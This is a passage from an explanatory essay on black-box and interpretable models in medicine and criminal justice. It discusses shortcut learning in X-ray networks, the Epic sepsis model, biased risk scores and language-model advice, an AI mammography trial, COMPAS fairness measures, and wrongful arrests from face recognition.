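They conclude that hospitals should not use such models without first applying explanation methods, because a test at another hospital can also miss a shortcut. For example, networks can recognise a patient's sex at a new hospital. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that partly relies on sex will look accurate at both. This is a good argument against relying on outside tests alone, though the researchers also needed the edited images to confirm what the explanation methods suggested.

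A description of where the images came from was enough to predict the problem, so opacity doesn't explain why the original groups missed it. DeGrave and colleagues also tried simpler models, and their performance dropped at least as much. Careful data collection may prevent some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in an open dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

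These were research models. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of imaging models fit for clinical use, and shortcuts were a major reason.

### A simple model that was secret

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked its scores for 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

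Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the hospital stays studied, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It gave alerts for 6,971 stays, about one in eight of which involved sepsis. Doctors had already begun timely treatment in most of the cases it caught. It identified only 183 cases in which a patient with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

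Much of the gap between the two figures came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and counted its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. A model can do well on this definition by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which is of little use to the doctor. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and left out scores from after the clinician had intervened. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Singh says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that is not clinically meaningful.

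This sepsis model, which Epic owned, was a penalised logistic regression, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Such a model uses a single weighted sum, with a penalty during training that keeps the weights small, so it was not opaque in the way that a deep network is. Outsiders could not simply inspect it because Epic kept it secret. If they could have, they might have noticed that it used antibiotics as a predictor, which Wong and colleagues give as one possible reason for its poor results. But the weights alone would not have revealed how Epic had defined sepsis.

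Epic's second version, from 2022, is harder to read but works better. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the original's from 0.65 to 0.84. This comparison shows that a readable type of model is not necessarily safer.

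The new figures may slightly overstate the model's performance. Following Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the definition of sepsis within the first hour and did not yet have a blood count, which removed 10–30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) indicates that the new version was also trained on the same definition of sepsis that the researchers used to test it. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of the remaining cases, 74–87% of alerts were still false. That threshold was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or miss most cases.

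Results for the original version had varied even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, and 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using it.

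### Cost in place of need

A badly chosen target also caused one of the best-known cases of unfairness in medicine. US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a score that predicts how much a patient's care will cost in the coming year. Patients whose scores were in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

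The score did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

US health care spends an average of 1,801 dollars less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimates Black patients' need. To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, Black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5% of those who automatically qualified.

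They then trained new models in the same way but with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The second model was worse at finding expensive patients. The 3% of patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first model.

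A readable formula for predicting cost would have had this flaw too, and opacity didn't hide it. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they had the score's inputs and outputs, knew what it was designed to predict, and could compare it with separate health data such as blood tests. They describe this access as unusual, so secrecy may have delayed the discovery. But the main fault was in the specification, since the score met one reasonable standard of group fairness (equal accuracy about cost) and failed another (equal treatment of equally sick people).

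### Missed diagnoses and race in X-rays

A model underdiagnoses when it labels a sick person as healthy, which can delay treatment. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, examined deep networks trained on three large collections of chest X-rays and a fourth that combined several sources. The networks consistently underdiagnosed groups that the health system already serves poorly, such as Black patients and female patients.

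Newer models have similar problems. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model trained on both images and text. Among women whose X-rays showed a problem, the share the model wrongly labelled as healthy differed by around 20 percentage points between those over 80 and those aged 18 to 40.

Black-box access is enough to find such gaps, but people can overlook them for years if developers publish only an overall accuracy figure. Finding them also requires correct labels. The labels in many X-ray collections come from radiologists' reports, so if radiologists miss a disease more often in one group, a network that repeats their errors will appear correct.

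One possible cause of the gaps is that networks can identify a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally thought was almost impossible. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms, and these results held at hospitals that had not supplied training data.

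The researchers tried to find out how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body type reached only 0.65. Removing the information about bone density from the X-rays made little difference. In most cases, networks predicted race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole, and they could still predict it from filtered images in which a person could not make out any anatomy. Even when the researchers covered the regions that heat maps had highlighted, the AUC stayed at 0.67 or above.

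The researchers had trained the networks themselves, with full access to them and a precise target, but the networks were so opaque that they still could not say which features of the images the networks used. The explanation may differ between kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race much less accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, apparently through known differences between the groups of patients. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn race from vital signs alone, which are much simpler data than images.

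The ability to predict race from an X-ray doesn't prove that a diagnostic network uses race. To test this for one patient, an examiner would submit the same X-ray with only the race changed, as the complaints board did with Eric's eyebrows, but nobody knows which pixels to edit. Examiners can therefore measure group fairness for these networks but have no direct test of individual fairness. Removing race from the patient's record doesn't prevent a network from using it, because the image still contains information about race.

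### Language models and the patient's description

A patient's race is much easier to change in a written case. A team led by Mahmud Omar published a large test of this kind in 2025, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) summarises. The team wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases, keeping the medical facts the same but changing the social description. They collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine language models.

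All nine models changed their advice depending on the patient's social or demographic group. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment more often if the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as for other patients. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. Neither clinical reasoning nor medical guidelines justified these differences.

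*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) found related problems in three Chinese language models. One of them, Qwen, recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and estimated that women needed less pain medication. *Same child, different risk* (2026) also found demographic bias in how language models explain childhood obesity.

Because these cases were simulated, they don't show how often biased advice has reached real patients. But researchers can detect this kind of bias even in an opaque model, if they think to vary the right detail. They still have to decide which differences are unjustified. For instance, a doctor may have good reason to keep a homeless patient in hospital longer if the patient has nowhere to recover. A language model's answer doesn't reliably reveal whether the advice was based on such a reason, and any explanation the model gives has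 to be checked too.

### A trial with 106,000 women

In most of these cases, researchers found the flaw by comparing a model's outputs with other data, such as health records or X-rays from another hospital. A randomised trial extends this approach by measuring what happens to patients when doctors use a system. This does not require understanding how the system works.

The largest example is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial system scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers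 by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. This rate is a good measure of harm because it includes cancers that the screening missed.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
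| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared. The trial was designed to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. So the trial met its goal, but it didn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

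The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Most of the 80 or so extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may well save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and this analysis doesn't include deaths.

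Even so, the trial is much stronger evidence than an accuracy figure from old images. With the system, women had results at least as good on the main measure and no more false alarms, and radiologists had less work. The trial tested the radiologists and the system together, so the results include any cases in which a radiologist trusted a wrong score.

### London's argument

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors already often use treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Patients accept these drugs because there is good evidence that they work.

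London also thinks that medical explanations are less reliable than people assume. Theories about disease are often incomplete or wrong, and treatments that made sense in theory have harmed patients. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave heart attack survivors certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death. A randomised trial then found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. London concludes that it would be a mistake to prefer a less accurate system because somebody can explain it. In London's view, regulators should instead demand careful evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a particular task, and limit its use to that task.

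The asthma case is a problem for this view. A trial of the pneumonia networks might have revealed the flaw, but only after patients with asthma had died at home. Reading the rules revealed it before anyone was at risk. London could reply that doctors would never start a trial without earlier checks, just as they don't give people a new drug without testing it in the laboratory. That seems right, but it means that understanding the model still matters before the trial begins.

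Another objection is that a network's performance may not carry over to new populations as well as a drug's does. Aspirin acts on human bodies, which are broadly similar everywhere, but a network may also depend on the brand of scanner or the way a hospital stores its images, as in the pneumonia study. A trial may no longer apply after a hospital replaces its scanners, and nobody can predict which changes matter without knowing what the network relies on.

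The network itself can change too. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the Swedish trial used version 1.7.0 of a system called Transpara. The trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, and these results were published in January 2026. Developers can release several new versions between enrolment and publication.

Trials can also miss harm to small groups. Suppose 5% of the women in the Swedish trial belonged to a minority group. Each half of the trial would then include about 2,650 of them, and at the normal rate fewer than five would have an interval cancer. If AI doubled their risk, the expected result would be about nine cases against five. But even if AI made no difference, chance would put at least nine of 14 cases in the AI group about one time in five. So the trial could not have detected even a doubling of the risk for these women.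 The trial found that sensitivity improved consistently across age and breast density. Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* notes that the researchers did not collect information on race or ethnicity, so the trial could not check whether the improvement also held across racial and ethnic groups.

Drug trials have the same weakness with small groups, and doctors make up for it partly with their knowledge of biology. If a drug leaves the body through the kidneys, they lower the dose for patients with kidney disease without waiting for a separate trial. There is usually no comparable knowledge about a deep network. Hospitals can make up for some of this by testing a system on their own patients before they switch it on and continuing to compare its results between groups, roughly as Wong and colleagues recommend for the sepsis model. Local tests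 are much cheaper than a trial, but they need enough patients and a reliable record of who was ill.

London's argument therefore works best for a narrow task with a clear outcome and a stable setting, such as a national screening programme. It is weaker where the outcome is disputed, as with sepsis, or where doctors' own decisions change the outcome, as with pneumonia.

### What regulators require

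The rules in the United States and the European Union are mostly closer to London's view than to a demand for readable models. In the US, software that analyses medical images counts as a medical device, and its maker generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. For many such products, the maker must show that the software is about as safe and effective as a device already on the market, usually through accuracy tests and seldom through a randomised trial.

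Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that analyses images does not qualify, so adding a heat map would not free an X-ray network from FDA review. Since the end of 2022, US law has also allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device itself. The maker can then retrain a model within the limits of that plan without a new application, which partly addresses the problem of changing versions.

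In the EU, makers of medical devices must provide clinical evidence and keep monitoring their products after sale. An independent body must assess most diagnostic software. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for makers of medical AI that needs such an assessment. They must examine their training data for possible bias, keep records and state how accurate the system is, including for particular groups where appropriate. They must make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it properly, but the Act doesn't require them to explain how a network's weights produce that output.

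These additional EU duties did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

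## Risk scores and face recognition in criminal justice

COMPAS, which many US courts use to predict re-arrest, is a standard example in debates about black-box AI. It is a score based on a questionnaire and criminal records, not a deep network. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that Northpointe (now Equivant), the company that makes COMPAS, derives a set of scores from 137 questions. Northpointe told the reporters that its formula considers education and employment, but it kept the calculations secret. In 2018 the company said that the risk score itself uses only six inputs. Police use face recognition, which does rely on deep networks, to identify suspects. Comparing it with COMPAS helps to separate the problems that come from opaque networks from those that don't.

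### ProPublica's figures and the developer's reply

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where courts mainly used it to decide whether to release people before trial. ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% had errors.

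They counted anyone arrested again within two years as a reoffender, and anyone whose risk COMPAS rated medium or high as flagged. The table uses the cases for which ProPublica judged it had two years of information.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
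| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been flagged as higher risk. It concluded that the risk score was biased.

The developer, Equivant, replied that these error rates ignore the difference in reoffending between the groups. Its *Response to ProPublica* instead defends the score on how well it ranks people within each group and on the share of flagged people who reoffend. ProPublica's own analysis found little difference between white and Black defendants on either measure. The score correctly ranked the risks of two white defendants 62.5% of the time and those of two Black defendants 62.3% of the time.

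*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) says that ProPublica's findings "were not validated". But ProPublica published its data, so the error rates are easy to reproduce, and the dispute is over how to interpret them.

The data did contain a serious mistake. ProPublica dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly changed the disputed error rates, because each is a share of reoffenders alone or of non-reoffenders alone. Adding reoffenders doesn't change the share of them that the score missed, as long as the extra people resemble the rest. It does raise the share of flagged people who reoffend, so the figures of 63% and 59% are too high.

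ProPublica also found a gap between the sexes that got much less attention. Among people rated high risk, 61.2% of men and 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. COMPAS looked fair to Black and white defendants by the developer's preferred standard, but it failed a similar test for men and women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why fairness measures conflict

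ProPublica and the developer could both be right about the numbers because they used different measures of group fairness, and these measures usually can't all be equal across groups at once. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 50% of group A and 30% of group B will reoffend. In both groups, a score flags 70% of the reoffenders, and 70% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
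|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 150 | 90 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

The score flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both. But people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group.

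The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general formula in 2017. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, s is the share of reoffenders flagged, and v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, then

false positive rate = s × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

When s and v are the same for two groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ, unless the score produces no false positives (v = 1) or flags nobody. A court could equalise the rates in the example by flagging another 120 people in group B who would not reoffend. But then only half of those flagged in group B would reoffend, compared with 70% in group A.

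Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for scores that are probabilities. Suppose the scores are accurate on average within each group, so that 30 out of every 100 people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. Let reoffenders have an average score of y in both groups, and non-reoffenders an average score of x in both. Since each group's average score has to equal its reoffending rate,

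0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5

0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which means perfect prediction. Any imperfect score therefore lacks at least one of these three kinds of equality, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate.

Publishing the formula for COMPAS would not remove this conflict between measures, because the conflict is arithmetic and arises whether the risk ratings come from a deep network, a short list of rules or a judge. Somebody still has to choose which measure to use. A defendant who would not reoffend has good reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the chance of being wrongly rated high risk and possibly jailed as a result. A judge who wants "high risk" to mean the same thing for everyone would reasonably prefer the developer's measure.

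False positive rates can also mislead because they depend on whom the police arrest, as Corbett-Davies and Goel pointed out in 2018. If police arrested another 300 people from group A for trivial offences, and none were flagged and none reoffended, the group's false positive rate would fall from 30% to 18.8% without anyone being treated better. The developer's measure has a similar weakness, since it counts arrests instead of crimes. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, more of its flagged residents will be rearrested, and the flags will seem more accurate than they are.

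### Guessing at a secret formula

Besides comparing error rates, ProPublica used a regression to estimate whether race affected the score after allowing for age, sex, previous offences and later reoffending. It reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker dispute that inference in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018). They partly reconstructed COMPAS from the Broward data and found that it seems to depend on age in a more complicated way than its creators had described. Once they subtracted this age effect, the score no longer necessarily depended on race.

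Such a mistake can arise because ProPublica's regression sorted people into three age groups, the middle one running from 25 to 45. Suppose a score ignores race and gives 6 points to people in the middle group who are under 35 and 4 points to the rest. If 70% of the Black defendants in the group are under 35 but only 40% of the white ones, the average score is 5.4 for Black defendants and 4.8 for white defendants. A regression that controls only for age group would attribute the difference to race.

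Rudin and her co-authors argue that outsiders with slightly different assumptions reach opposite conclusions about whether COMPAS depends on race, and that publishing the formula would settle the matter in minutes. They do not prove that COMPAS ignores race. The problem is secrecy, which disclosure can fix, and has little to do with the model's complexity.

They consider it more important that some people had low scores for violence despite long criminal records, which suggests that somebody may have entered the wrong data. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with an excellent prison record, had a high COMPAS score when a board denied him parole. He found a wrong answer on his questionnaire, but he couldn't show how much it mattered because the weights were secret.

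### A short list of rules

A simple formula can match COMPAS's accuracy. Dressel and Farid showed in 2018 that a weighted sum of two features, age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending in the Broward data with 66.8% accuracy. COMPAS was 65.4% accurate, and predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 54.9% of the time.

People recruited online, who presumably had no special knowledge of crime, also read short descriptions of defendants and predicted whether they would reoffend. The majority vote was right 67% of the time. The descriptions left out race, but among defendants who did not reoffend, the participants still wrongly predicted that 37% of Black defendants and 27% of white defendants would. So a gap in false positive rates can arise without a secret formula and without anyone knowing the defendant's race.

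Rudin and other colleagues produced an even simpler model, a list of rules that a computer searched for and proved to be the best of its kind for the data. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences,
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

The rule list predicts no arrest for anyone who matches none of its rules, and it is about as accurate as COMPAS. If a court regards sex as a protected attribute, the list violates individual fairness, because it gives a 19-year-old man with no record a different prediction from a 19-year-old woman with no record. Anyone can see this flaw by reading the first rule, without the verification software that a network would need.

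Rudin bases her case for inherently interpretable models on examples like this. She argues that when data consist of meaningful features, such as age and previous convictions, complex models are rarely much more accurate than simple ones. Many models usually have nearly the same accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Readable models also help people notice mistakes in the data, which can lead to a better model. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder alternative would be to require companies that sell black boxes to report how accurate an interpretable model would be.

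Good evidence supports her claim about such data. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* compared models on data from Florida and Kentucky, and several interpretable ones predicted reoffending as well as the black boxes did and better than COMPAS. But the models did not transfer well between the two states, so readable models still need local testing. In 2025, Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of readable model, each a sum of separate curves, with seven other kinds of model on 20 datasets, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. The readable pneumonia model described earlier also nearly matched the old networks.

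Deep networks far outperform readable models on images and language. A weighted sum of pixel values classifies only about 40% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while the best deep networks exceed 99%. No model that a person could read through writes text nearly as well as current language models. Some designs make part of a network readable. Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) built an image classifier that first scores concepts such as "has wings" and then adds up the scores with known weights. It reached 72% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76% for an ordinary version of the same network. But a deep network still calculates the concept scores, so a user can see that the classifier detected wings but not why.

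This difference probably comes from the data. Whether somebody gets arrested again depends on jobs, friends, luck and policing, most of which no questionnaire records, so a short list of rules can predict it about as well as a complex model. A photograph usually contains all the information needed to identify what is in it, but that information is spread over thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually, and extracting it takes a lot of computation. Rudin's proposal therefore seems right for risk scores, where courts would lose little or no accuracy by following it, but it leaves open what police should do about face recognition.

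### How a network matches faces

A face recognition network converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, called a template. Training adjusts the network so that photographs of the same person produce similar templates, but nobody can say what each number in a template stands for. To compare two photographs, the system calculates a similarity score for their templates and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold set by the system's owner.

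Face recognition has become much more accurate. In the presentation *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares two photographs of John Lennon taken at different ages. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them. With one of these algorithms, 48% of pairs of photographs of different people would have scored at least as high as the two of Lennon. With two algorithms from 2024 and 2025, fewer than one in two million such pairs would have scored that high.

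Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, but identifying a suspect means searching a database of N people. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is f, then the chance of at least one false match in a search for somebody who isn't in the database is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

which is roughly N × f when that product is small. Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a system with f = 1 in a million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a match, so with 10,000 visitors a day, the casino would wrongly identify about five of them daily. At the same threshold, a search of a police database with 12 million faces would produce about 12 false matches on average. Police therefore need a much stricter threshold or a way to sort through the candidates. Some search algorithms don't work by separate comparisons, and the formula does not apply to them.

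### Error rates by group

NIST has measured how these errors differ between groups without inspecting any weights. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them as black boxes on photographs that the developers have never seen. For its first large report on the subject, in 2019, NIST tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images. It found that false matches in one-to-one comparisons were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The results varied widely between algorithms. According to a summary of the report (Explore AI Ethics, 2019), some highly accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives.

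Large gaps remain in more recent results. Grother reports false match rates for an algorithm from March 2023, with the threshold set to give about one false match per 33,000 comparisons overall. The rates below are for pairs of different people of the same sex, age group and country of birth.

| Group | False matches |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20–35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
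| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

The highest rate is more than 200 times the lowest. When another algorithm searched a database for people who were not in it, it returned a false match for about one in 16 East Asian women and about one in 1,300 East European men.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that dark or badly framed pictures mostly cause false negatives, in which the system fails to recognise someone. The gaps in false positives between groups remain even when every picture is sharp, possibly because the training data contained too few faces from some groups. Some algorithms developed in China have low false positive rates for Chinese faces, which supports this explanation.

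The effect on the public also depends on whom the police search for and whose faces are in the database. Grother gives the example of a database with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. If the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the smaller group, 1 in 10 million within the larger one, and zero between them, then 1,000 searches for people from each group produce about 200 false matches for the smaller group and 8 for the larger. So a person can face a higher risk of a false match because the police department chose a particular algorithm, or because the database contains many people who look like them.

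The drugstore chain Rite Aid used face recognition in its shops to look for known shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. False positives were more common in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities. US regulators banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

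### Wrongful arrests

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) keeps a count of people in the US whom police wrongfully arrested after a false face recognition match. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, name 14, from Nijeer Parks in New Jersey in 2019 to Beau Burgess in Florida in August 2025. In June 2026, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* put the number at 15. The Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine in March.

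The total has probably grown since. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes the case of a 38-year-old man in Jacksonville, and a court in Kentucky considered another case in November. Neither man appears to be among the 14 the ACLU named, which would bring the publicly known cases to at least 16. There are surely others, because people can't report a false match they never learn about. Nobody knows how many searches police have run, so we can't calculate an error rate from these cases.

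In most of these cases, routine police work would have revealed the mistake. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking, and the suspect on video was not pregnant. In New York, Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Robert Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant where a man had tried to lure a child, and according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, a search of licence plate records found no trace of his car near the scene.

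Officers often believed they had confirmed the match. In at least seven cases, they put the person's photograph in a lineup and a witness picked it out. This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the system had searched an enormous database for the face most similar to the suspect's. Even an innocent person it found would probably look more like the suspect than anyone else in the lineup, so the witness can pick the wrong person because of the same resemblance that produced the false match.

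An officer's own comparison has the same weakness, and people are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces. In an experiment that White and colleagues published in 2015, people had to find a person in a list of eight candidates chosen by a passport system. They made mistakes in more than half of the cases with adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Police systems often return a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores, which makes human review even more important. Grother notes that the algorithm's false alarm rate in such a system is 100% whenever the right person is not in the database.

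Yu and Wessler report that most of the known victims are Black. This fits NIST's measurements, but police may also search for Black suspects more often, or have more photographs of Black people in their databases.

The opacity of the networks contributed to these arrests, since nobody could find out why the system had matched two faces. But officers could have checked whether a suspect was in the right state without knowing that. Many departments already had policies that treated a match only as a lead, and officers ignored them. Detroit now forbids officers to request a warrant based only on a match and a photo lineup, and Indiana has a similar law. More than 20 US cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of face recognition entirely.

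Courts are starting to take the same view. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit over the face recognition match in November 2026. The judge ruled that police may not arrest someone on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective did not have immunity at this stage. The case has not gone to trial. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which Angela Lipps, who was jailed on a warrant from North Dakota, makes a similar argument.

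### What defendants can find out

Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail for bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face recognition search and sent back Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that face recognition had identified Williams, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that somebody had "recognized" her. According to Yu and Wessler, the officers did not mention face recognition when they applied for the warrants. Even the police couldn't have looked up the system's error rate, because they didn't know which system had been used.

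A Washington Post investigation, summarised in the AI Incident Database, found that police often failed to tell defendants about the use of face recognition.

A New Jersey appeals court addressed this problem in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). After a robbery, local investigators searched for the suspect's face without success, and then the New York police found Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses picked him out of a set of photographs. His lawyers asked for information about the search, and the court ordered prosecutors to provide it because he needed it to challenge the identification. Their list included:

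- the name and version of the software, and its source code;
- the measurements it uses to describe a face;
- its error rates, including its results in NIST's tests;
- the original photograph and any edited copies;
- the other candidates and their scores;
- the training of the person who ran the search.

Deep networks make some of these items less useful than they sound. The source code would mostly describe how to multiply and add, and the network has no list of measurements, such as the distance between the eyes, that a lawyer could question. But nobody needs to understand the network to use the other items. If a second candidate scored almost as high as Arteaga, or if an officer had edited the suspect's photograph before searching, a jury could easily see why that matters. With the software's name and version, the defence could also look up how often it confuses people of the same sex,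 age and origin.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court had been less demanding about COMPAS in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge mentioned his high risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose calculation was secret. The court rejected his appeal, reasoning that he could check the answers on his questionnaire and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it forbade judges to use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required a written warning about the scores' limits, including the secrecy of the calculation.

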